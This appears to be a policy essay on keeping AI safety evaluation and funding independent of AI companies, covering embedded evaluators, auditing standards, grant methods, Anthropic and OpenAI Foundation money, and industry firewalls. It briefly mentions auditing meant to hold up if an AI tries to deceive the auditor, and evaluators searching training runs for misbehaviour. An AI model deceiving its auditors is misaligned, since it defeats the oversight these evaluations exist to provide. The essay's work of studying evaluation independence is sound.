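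OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give them the same access as employees. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.

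Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This is better than silence, but the confirmation requirement gives OpenAI a say over its own staff's testimony, and OpenAI has already dismissed safety researchers who worked with outside evaluators.

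Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is the least independent of the four. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may still find serious problems and help OpenAI fix them, but its work does not count as an independent check.

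### Standards, and who should choose the auditor

Reports from embedded evaluators are hard to compare if each team negotiates different access. AVERI, an institute that develops standards for AI auditing, has tried to solve this with four "AI Assurance Levels". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the lowest level as an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and the highest as continuous checking that should still work if the company or its AI tries to deceive the auditor. With such a label, readers could see at once that six days on a company's premises provide less assurance than permanent access.

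The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets terms for individual evaluations, and METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute in public. This would make it harder for a company to steer an evaluator towards harmless questions, provided the evaluator can object when an important claim is missing.

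None of these standards changes who picks the evaluator, and evidence from another field suggests that this matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose a group of these factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

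AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where the government could require every factory to have an audit, and where pollution auditors were fairly interchangeable. AI companies mostly take part by choice, and very few organisations can examine a frontier model. Random assignment may have to wait until more organisations can do this, but a common fund and repeat checks by a second evaluator could start now.

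### Terms to require in a contract

Until someone other than the company being tested assigns and pays evaluators, they have to protect themselves through their contracts. Each of these terms would have prevented or reduced a problem described above.

- The evaluator may name its sponsor, and describe what data the sponsor can see, from the first day. Epoch AI had to wait for OpenAI's permission.
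- The company promises in writing not to use test problems for training or development, and announces no score until the evaluator has checked it on a holdout set. OpenAI's promise about FrontierMath was verbal and covered only training.
- The contract lists every permitted reason for a redaction, and the company's board or trustees receive the full text. Anthropic removed most of METR's most informative evidence.
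- The evaluator can follow evidence beyond the agreed scope. OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, which left out earlier incidents in training.
- Access and free computing continue for a fixed period whatever the evaluator finds. METR admitted that concern about future invitations affected some of its judgment calls.
- Employees can speak to the evaluator without fear of punishment, and the evaluator can publish what they say without the company's confirmation. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lacks this second right.
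- Each report discloses its authors' close ties to the company, and they may not take a job there for a year afterwards. METR's general statement about friendships doesn't tell readers which reports they might affect.

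## Sharing grant decisions among several people

A researcher who needs a grant can seldom bargain with the field's largest funder. A donor who worries about having too much influence can let other people choose some of the grants. There are four common ways to do this, and the donor keeps some control in each.

| Method | Who chooses the grants | What the donor still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of outside reviewers | Reviewers score proposals, often only as advice | Who the reviewers are, and usually the final decision |
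| Regranting | Each regrantor alone, within a budget | Who gets a budget and how large it is |
| Pooled fund | The fund's staff or advisers | Whether to keep contributing |
| Lottery | Chance, among proposals that pass a quality bar | The bar, the eligible topics and the total |

Only a pooled fund brings in more donors. With the other methods, the people deciding on grants may still all depend on a single source of money. For example, the FTX Future Fund gave many regrantors budgets in 2022, and those budgets disappeared when FTX collapsed that November.

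### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines a panel with something close to regranting. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

1. Speculators screen the applications and give small early grants to those they approve.
2. Each recommender states how valuable further money would be to each applicant. They set the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and can adjust the curve in between.
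3. The recommenders discuss each application, leaving out anyone with a conflict of interest, and revise their numbers.
4. Tallinn rates the recommenders in the same way, stating how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar.
5. Software hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, who passes it to the applicant they value most. The software then lowers both values and repeats.
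6. Tallinn looks at the result and can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a donor has $60,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so the two take turns giving away $10,000. The more money an applicant has received from any source, the less Ana and Ben each value giving it another $10,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |
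| Y | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Z | 0 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Ben likes X best at the start. But Ana gives X $10,000 before his first turn, so he values the next $10,000 for X at 6 and gives his money to Z.

| Turn | Value of the next $10,000 to each applicant | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana | X 10, Y 7, Z 0 | X |
| 2. Ben | X 6, Y 3, Z 7 | Z |
| 3. Ana | X 8, Y 7, Z 0 | X |
| 4. Ben | X 4, Y 3, Z 6 | Z |
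| 5. Ana | X 6, Y 7, Z 0 | Y |
| 6. Ben | X 4, Y 2, Z 5 | Z |

Z ends up with half the money, although Ana thinks it deserves nothing. Other ways of using the same scores give very different results.

| Who decides | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben take turns | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| The software averages their values | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Ana decides alone | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

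Averaging two recommenders' values moves money from a project that one of them strongly supports to projects that both find acceptable. The fund designed the S-process to favour projects with one enthusiastic supporter instead. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the choice. A simulated recommender that averaged everyone's values also allocated about a tenth of the money.

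Recommenders can game the system by scoring dishonestly. If Ben went first and scored honestly, his first $10,000 would go to X. If he pretended that X was worthless, he could leave Ana to fund it and spend all his money on Z. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Chen that the funder should move last partly to check for this kind of behaviour.

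### What Tallinn and the organisers still control

Moving last gives the donor a lot of power. In the example, a donor who disliked the result could stop trusting Ben, and Z would get nothing. Tallinn can also bypass the process, as he did for Tegmark's group.

The 2025 round had six recommenders on its main track, three on a Freedom track concerned with AI concentrating authority, and three on a Fairness track concerned with using AI to help the disempowered. The fund expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to allocate $2 million to $4 million each. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, nearly eight times the $1.8 million directed by the Fairness recommenders. Either Tallinn trusted the Fairness group less, or its members saw fewer projects worth funding. The fund could settle this by publishing how much he deferred to each track.

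Administrators can also influence grant decisions. Habryka told Chen that the fund had suddenly blocked early grants to all advocacy organisations, about 25 of which had been expecting money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was planning a competing platform at the time, so he had a reason to be critical. If his account is right, a few administrators delayed funding for a whole category of work without scoring any of the proposals.

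### Where the money went

According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the $34.33 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. The largest recommendation was $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. The second largest was $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, was recommended for $1.5 million.

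The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to depend less on Tallinn. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb was a second funder in early 2021, according to the fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement*, and the Future of Life Institute co-funded a round in 2023.

The fund now tries to attract other donors through its grantees. In 2025 it offered $8.83 million as matching pledges, which recipients could claim only by raising money elsewhere. Each recipient chose a rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for every outside dollar. FAR AI chose 25 cents, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. Together, the recipients would need about $15.4 million from other donors to collect everything. This is a cheap way to reduce dependence on Tallinn, though it works badly for a new group that knows no other donors. The fund also published a list of funding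 opportunities beyond what Tallinn would pay for.

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, partly through separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders. It created these rounds partly to fund work that earlier rounds had neglected, but Tallinn pays for all of them.

### Regranting at Manifund

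Each Manifund regrantor decides alone, so an applicant refused by one can try another. When necessary, Manifund can pay a grantee within a week of a regrantor's recommendation. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, to 201 projects since the programme began. The 146 grants in its 2025 programme averaged about $14,000, far less than a typical grant from a large funder.

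Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for donations, describes several early grants to people whom larger funders later supported. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million. Regrantors also gave $38,000 to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which had no previous outside funding and now has five full-time staff.

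Manifund calculates that if the Timaeus grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the total Manifund has regranted so far. The comparison is generous, because Manifund picked its best results from hundreds of grants while it was fundraising, and the value of this grant depends on a single later decision by Coefficient Giving. The grant shows that regrantors can find a project early, but not that they want to fund different things from the dominant funder.

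A $7,200 grant to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, is better evidence of a difference. Long had been unsure whether to ask for money, and the grant paid for five weeks of his research. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Good Ventures stopped funding this subject in 2024, so it mattered that other people could fund it.

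In 2026 Manifund wants regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their budgets themselves. That would raise money, but a regrantor who spends their own money is a donor, so no one would be handing control of that money to someone else.

### Pooled funds

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving reorganised its programmes into funds that several donors can join. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of its money across all causes that year, though their share of its AI safety grants may be quite different. The same staff still choose the grants, so new donors do not bring independent judgment to those decisions.

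Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund has more than 2,000 individual donors. Before making a grant from it, Longview asks whether the project would benefit from diverse funding, since some grantees need to show that they are independent of major funders and companies. So many small donors would struggle to pressure a grantee, but they also can't supervise Longview's staff closely.

Habryka's platform, *Lightcone Commons*, spreads both the funding and the choice of projects across several people. Donors can follow any of its evaluators, bring their own or pick projects themselves. If one donor wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the rest. Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make.

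When applications opened, donors had tentatively offered about $24 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million of this if others matched it, and about 59% of the total would come from other donors. The Herfindahl index for these offers is 0.25, equivalent to four equal funders, compared with the maximum of 1 for Tallinn's own 2025 round. Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by mid-November.

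Evaluators earn a 2% fee only on money that donors direct through them. The fee attracts good people to tedious work, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what rich donors already like. A flat fee for each round would remove that incentive.

Pooling also does little for grantees if all the donors lose money at once. Chen asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One relayed Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Government money is less exposed to such a crash. Britain's AI Security Institute leads a coalition of funders, including some AI companies, that has put together £27 million for alignment research, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

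### Lotteries

In a grant lottery, reviewers discard the weak proposals and a random draw picks the winners from the rest. No AI safety funder appears to have tried this, so the evidence comes from other fields. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't choose between proposals close to the funding cut-off.

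The main argument for a lottery is that reviewers often disagree about good proposals. Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, all of which had eventually won funding. Ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications. This suggests that choosing among good applications is already partly a matter of chance, though it doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise bad ones. A formal lottery at least gives no advantage to applicants who have friends among the reviewers.

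Applicants may be less keen on lotteries. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants, 63% accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grant.

A lottery is a poor fit for hits-based giving because it could discard the one proposal that an expert correctly judged exceptional. A funder could instead fund its clear favourites directly and draw lots among the borderline cases. This would be especially useful in fields where everyone qualified to judge the applicants knows them personally. Whoever sets the quality bar could still exclude an unwelcome topic, so the funder should publish that bar before applications open.

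### Do these methods fund different work?

Tallinn's 2025 round supported several organisations of the kinds Good Ventures had stopped funding. Its recommendations included $1.31 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. But this may only show that Tallinn and Moskovitz have different tastes. A better test is whether different recommenders spending the same donor's money choose different projects.

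The three tracks fund different projects to some extent. Of the 88 projects on the fund's 2025 list, 33 got money from only one track and nine got money from all three, not counting the simulated average recommender. Some of these differences are misleading, because a track might give nothing to a project that another track had already funded fully. But the Fairness recommenders, who included Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, supported some work that neither of the other tracks funded, such as a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University.

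Manifund's regrantors and Tallinn's recommenders support only some of the same organisations. Three of the eight projects that received the most from the regrantors in the 2025 programme come from organisations on Tallinn's list: Forethought, Lightcone and AI Digest. The other five include a small research group in Sydney and a feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI.

Critics could still object that all these people belong to one community and reproduce its views. The names lend this some support. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were recommenders for Tallinn in 2025 and are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* names 34 people. Six work at Anthropic, and one is married to Manifund's founder, which the post discloses. Its category for people with interesting networks has only one name, a student on leave to work at an AI safety research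 centre. Manifund admits that the list needs more people like that.

Li (2017) studied grant panels at the National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers favoured work related to their own, but were also better at judging its quality. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. This supports including reviewers from inside the field on a panel, but not filling the whole panel with them.

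Funders from outside the community have different priorities. Humanity AI, an initiative of ten American foundations, offers $10 million in its *Open Call for Proposals* for projects in which workers, students and artists decide how AI should affect them. Little on Tallinn's list resembles this, though most of these projects would probably not count as AI safety.

Inviting outsiders to recommend grants can achieve little. Members of the Fairness track made up a quarter of the recommenders but directed 5% of the money. A donor who wants outsiders' judgment to matter should promise them a fixed budget before seeing their choices, and let them return whatever they can't spend well.

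### The cost in time

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Tallinn's recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, but that he had sometimes spent several times as long. The table compares this with other methods, assuming a 2,000-hour working year for Coefficient Giving's investigators and the five hours a month Manifund suggests for regrantors.

| Grants | Time spent choosing them | Hours per $1 million |
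|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's 2025 round, $34.3 million | 12 recommenders, 30 hours each | 10 |
| The same round at three times the effort | 12 recommenders, 90 hours each | 31 |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025, $140 million | 3 full-time investigators | 43 |
| Manifund's 2025 programme, $2 million | 13 regrantors, 60 hours each | 390 |

These figures leave out managers, lawyers, speculators and software developers, and the investigators also help applicants develop their plans. Still, sharing decisions need not take more expert time than employing a few professional grantmakers, and it can use people who would never do the job full-time. Regranting is expensive per dollar mainly because the grants are so small.

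Donors have to spend time too. Habryka estimates that a donor to Lightcone Commons needs two or three hours per round if they bring an evaluator they already trust, about 10 hours if they have to work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 hours if they choose projects themselves.

Applicants wait longest under the S-process, which takes six to eight months, although early grants usually arrive within a month of approval. The process has also become harder to run, and Mowshowitz wrote that it "was clearly breaking down". The 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after screening, so a recommender who spends the official 30 hours has about nine minutes for each.

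With nine minutes per application, recommenders are likely to rely on what they already know about the applicants, which favours people in their own circle. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip subjects they don't know, so they can read the rest more carefully. But then an application from a stranger working on an unusual topic might go unread. The platform could prevent this by assigning every application to at least two evaluators.

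## Taking money from AI companies and their staff

A donor who shares grant decisions gives up some control, and the largest new donors haven't yet decided how much to give up. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders and employees hold or have promised shares worth several hundred billion dollars. Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. But if 1% of the Anthropic money went to safety work, that would be about $2.6 billion, roughly one and a half times what the seven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to spend in 2026.

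### What the money is worth

| Source | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $220 billion | The Foundation's board and staff | The Foundation owns the shares and must use them for its charitable mission |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $118 billion | Each founder | Not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic's board, for now | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a subsidiary it owns |
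| Anthropic's match for employees' gifts | $49 billion | Presumably the employees whose gifts it matches | A company programme with written terms |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $21 billion | Each employee | Irrevocable once a charity has the shares |

The OpenAI figure assumes the company's spring 2026 valuation of about $850 billion. The Anthropic figures use its closing share price of $87.64 on 23 November and draw on share counts and outside estimates compiled in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The four Anthropic rows in the table add up to about 18%, so the outside estimates may have missed some pledges or matching gifts.

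All these values move with the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and had fallen to $87.64 by the end of the third. Each $10 fall reduces the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $8.5 billion. A research group that hires people because it has been promised shares therefore has a financial stake in an AI company's success, whatever it thinks of the company's products.

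### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health and "AI resilience", its term for protecting society from the risks of AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the next year. According to the bulletin's forecast, it will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026. That would make it one of the field's largest funders, but the sum is little more than a thousandth of the Foundation's stake.

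Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took charge of the AI resilience programme in March 2026. He knows the subject far better than most foundation executives would. But if he still owns OpenAI shares, he has a financial interest in which risks the programme studies, and he should sell them or leave decisions on research that could embarrass OpenAI to someone else. The board above him can't easily check him, because nine of its eleven members are also directors of the company.

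The Foundation is a charity, so it can't give the money back to OpenAI's shareholders, and it has to list its grants on an annual tax return, though these filings often appear a year or more late. It has not said publicly how it will divide the $25 billion between health and AI resilience, or whether it will treat applications from groups that campaign against OpenAI fairly.

### Anthropic's fund, staff and founders

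Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggested that the fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and gave the effects of AI on jobs as an example. The announcement describes safety research mainly as something Anthropic does in-house, because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. Outside safety researchers may therefore get little from the fund.

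The fund is a limited liability company, not a charity, so it can make investments or payments that a charity would find difficult. It also doesn't have to follow the rules for private foundations, which must give away about 5% of their assets a year, avoid self-dealing and publish their grants. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the announcement with Anthropic's share-listing documents, filed eight days later, and found that Anthropic's board will decide who gets the money until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic promised to publish more about that structure in the coming months.

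Until then, the people choosing recipients have a duty to shareholders as well as to the public, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms. Anthropic's directors could probably consider the share price when deciding between, for example, a grant to retrain workers and a grant to a group that wants to limit the size of AI models, whereas a charity's directors would have to disregard it.

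The board can also choose to add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the $83 offer price. The first milestone is $124.50, and according to Token Runner, the price has to close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. Anthropic presents this as a way of sharing its success with the public, which is fair, but it also means that whoever runs the fund will have a bigger budget if the company grows quickly, and a smaller one if a law slows it down.

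Employees' pledges will probably reach charities sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching programme. The company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones, so an early employee who gives $1 million can direct $4 million to charity. The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, drew attention to that cost before the listing because shareholders bear it.

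Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026). Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The donor can't take the money back but can recommend where it goes, with no deadline. The charity publishes its grants without naming the donor behind each one, so a research group could get half its income from Anthropic employees and nobody outside the group could tell.

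The founders' pledges are the least certain. Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Canelakes reports that the company's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom, and restrictions on selling could last up to a year after the listing. None of this suggests that they will break their word, but a nonprofit can't pay salaries from a pledge. A founder could make the pledge more credible by transferring the shares irrevocably as soon as the restrictions end.

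### The votes of two charities' shares

Dario Amodei has the right to vote shares owned by two charities. Rijo found the two irrevocable proxies that give him this right among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing. A proxy doesn't normally give its holder any say in how a charity spends its money, so this is not evidence that Amodei directs the charities' grants.

The extra votes make little difference while the founders agree, since their special share already controls the general vote. They could matter if the founders disagreed, provided the proxies still apply now that the company is listed.

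The precedent could matter more than these two cases. The Public Benefit Fund holds Class N shares, which have no general vote but usually convert to voting Class A shares when they pass to an unconnected owner. Charities that received shares from the fund would therefore normally become voting shareholders. Any charity that agreed to let Anthropic's chief executive vote on its behalf would lose one of its few ways to object to what the company does. Charities would be wiser to refuse such a condition, or to sell the shares at once and invest the money outside AI.

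### Will the money steer the field?

Some people in AI safety fear that this wealth will push the field towards technical research that AI companies find acceptable. This could happen without anyone ordering it, because employees of the same company read the same documents, have many of the same friends and own the same shares. If enough of them donate in the belief that good research on the latest models is the way to make AI safe, groups that do this research will expand, while groups that want governments to stop companies building such models will struggle. Researchers choosing a career would notice which groups were hiring, and in a few years the field might have plenty of people who can find faults in a model but very few who are willing to argue that a company shouldn't have built it.

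The opposing view is that these donors know things other funders don't. Someone who has spent five years training AI models can often tell whether a proposed experiment would work. They may also be more frightened than an outsider would be, and more willing to fund something unusual. Individuals also have more legal freedom. A private foundation such as Good Ventures can't fund political campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying, while an Anthropic employee can donate to a lobbying group. Good Ventures' past withdrawals have also left several subjects in need of a new donor.

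Jaan Tallinn's grants are the best available evidence for this optimistic view. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his fund's 2025 round recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. A halt would presumably cut the value of Anthropic's shares sharply. However, Tallinn was rich before Anthropic existed and doesn't work there, whereas an employee who funded the same campaign might have to justify it to colleagues.

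Anthropic's own spending is harder to interpret. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards, so company money can pay for more than technical research. But a company that supports some regulation has good reason to fund people who want the same regulation. A donation to a group that opposed Anthropic's position on an important bill would be more surprising and more reassuring.

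The matching programme may unintentionally steer employees' donations away from lobbying groups. Such programmes usually cover only gifts to charities, which can do only limited lobbying. If Anthropic's does, a $1 million gift from an early employee becomes $4 million for a research nonprofit but stays $1 million for a lobbying group. Even an employee who thought lobbying was twice as useful per dollar would do better to fund research.

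AI safety may not be the donors' favourite cause. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing for the same money, and quotes the philosopher Peter Singer calling it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

The pessimists are probably right about the average employee, though wrong about some of the exceptions. A few dozen unusual donors could keep a small subject funded, as Manifund's regrantors did with research on AI consciousness, but they couldn't make up for a general shift in what people in the field consider sensible to work on. Researchers could test for such a shift by comparing groups of similar size and record that do and don't call for binding limits on AI companies. The pessimists would have a strong case if the groups calling for limits consistently grew more slowly as Anthropic's money arrived, and if this gap appeared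 in funding from Anthropic-linked donors but not from others.

### Company-funded research in medicine

No one has yet collected enough company-funded AI safety studies to compare them with independent ones. Medicine, where outcomes are much clearer, has dozens of such comparisons. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane systematic review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies that had other funding.

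| Outcome | Industry-funded compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

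If half of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about two-thirds of industry-funded studies did. The result on harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

By the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, industry-funded trials were about as good as the others, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Sloppier methods therefore don't explain the difference in results. The bias probably comes from other choices. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a flattering measure of success, leave a disappointing trial unpublished or describe a mediocre result warmly. It may also test drugs it has good reason to believe in, in which case some of the difference isn't bias.

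Each of these has a counterpart in AI safety. A company could fund tests for dangers its models don't have, or pay for research into defences it already sells. Checking the quality of individual papers wouldn't reveal this, because each one might be sound. Safeguards therefore have to cover which questions are studied and whether results are published. For this reason, some funds have tried to set up a firewall, a rule that prevents donors from choosing recipients, methods or which results are published.

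### Two firewalls in AI safety

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October it announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, funded by the four companies and philanthropists including Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, was to run the fund with advice from a committee of outside scientists, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies.

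Outside administration gave the fund only a partial firewall from the start, because company experts helped advise on the grants. The firewall weakened in 2025, when the Meridian Institute closed and the Forum took over the fund's management. The Forum's board is made up of representatives of its member companies, so an applicant who wants to study a weakness common to all their models now has to apply to an association those companies run. The Forum may well treat such an applicant fairly, but the arrangement no longer gives outsiders much reason to assume so. A fund that relies on a single outside administrator should name a replacement in advance.

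The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, keeps companies further from funding decisions. Its funders include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as governments and charities. The institute sets the list of research topics, and its staff and outside experts assess the proposals. When OpenAI contributed £5.6 million in February 2026, about a fifth of the £27 million total, it said the money would pay for more projects that had already passed review and would not influence the selection.

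| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | AI companies and philanthropists | Governments, charities and AI companies |
| Who selects projects | The companies' industry body, with outside advice | A government institute, with outside advice |
| Who owns the results | The founding announcement left this open | Usually the researchers' own institutions, as with most British research grants |
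| How companies could still influence it | They govern the body that runs the fund | They can stop contributing, and some advisers have company ties |

The Alignment Project's advisory board has included Zico Kolter, who oversees safety at OpenAI, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that competes for the same kind of grant. Advisers like these are hard to replace, and recusal should be enough to handle conflicts of interest over individual proposals. The project's scope is a bigger limitation. The project only funds research into controlling and aligning AI systems, so a political scientist who wanted to study whether companies keep their safety promises would have to apply elsewhere.

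### The Health Effects Institute

Air pollution research has a firewall with a much longer record. By the late 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's studies so much that new research settled little. An amendment to the Clean Air Act had also required carmakers to show that new emission controls didn't create health risks of their own. In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, to do research that both would have to take seriously.

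The EPA pays half of the institute's core budget, and car and engine makers pay the other half. Each company contributes according to its sales, so a company can't buy extra influence by giving more, and no single manufacturer can threaten to withdraw half the money. The sponsors comment on the institute's five-year research plans but don't choose the studies.

A research committee of independent scientists invites proposals, selects among them and supervises the work. When a study is finished, it goes to a separate review committee, whose members had no part in choosing it and so don't need to defend the choice. They write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which the institute publishes with the researchers' report, whether or not the results suit the sponsors. The institute doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for both sides to keep funding it.

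The arrangement faced its hardest test in the 1990s. Two large studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, one by Harvard researchers in six American cities and the other using American Cancer Society data. When the EPA used the studies to justify strict new limits, industry groups attacked the findings and demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised participants to keep private. Harvard and the Cancer Society instead gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which chose an independent team led by Daniel Krewski to repeat the analysis.

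| Extra risk of death in the most polluted city compared with the least | Original study | Reanalysis in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% |

The team also analysed the data in many other ways. It found that the risk varied with people's level of education and that sulphur dioxide was also linked to deaths, but the main result held. The institute, which got half its money from vehicle makers, had confirmed the evidence for rules that would be very expensive for them.

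The institute has also corrected its own work in the other direction. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that a standard setting in their statistical software had distorted a large institute-funded study of daily pollution and deaths. The institute published a reanalysis the next year that cut the estimated effect of pollution on deaths by about a third.

Neither episode ended the political argument. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed restricting its use of studies whose raw data weren't public, which would have excluded much of this research. A court threw out the final rule in 2021. The reanalysis did settle the narrower scientific question of whether the original researchers had done their calculations correctly, and few people now dispute that they had.

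An AI version of the institute would face two difficulties that the original did not. Many AI safety researchers need access that only a company can give, whereas pollution researchers can measure the air without a carmaker's permission. The Krewski reanalysis also took about three years, and in that time an AI company would have replaced the model being studied several times. The new institute would need guaranteed access to models and a faster procedure for urgent work.

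There is enough money to fund such an institute. If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund sold $2 billion of shares, less than 3% of its holding, and gave the proceeds irrevocably to the institute, it could spend 5%, or $100 million, a year. OpenAI's Foundation could give the same amount. Neither company could then cut the institute's budget after an unwelcome finding, and a fall in AI share prices wouldn't affect the budget much. The Public Benefit Fund's governance is still undecided, so this would be a good time for Anthropic to commit to a gift like this.

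### Terms a recipient can ask for

Until such an institute exists, a research group has to write protections against donor influence into its own gift agreements. Organisations that test a particular company's models or rate its safety should refuse all money from that company. Most others would lose more than they gained by refusing, and good terms can remove much of the risk of accepting.

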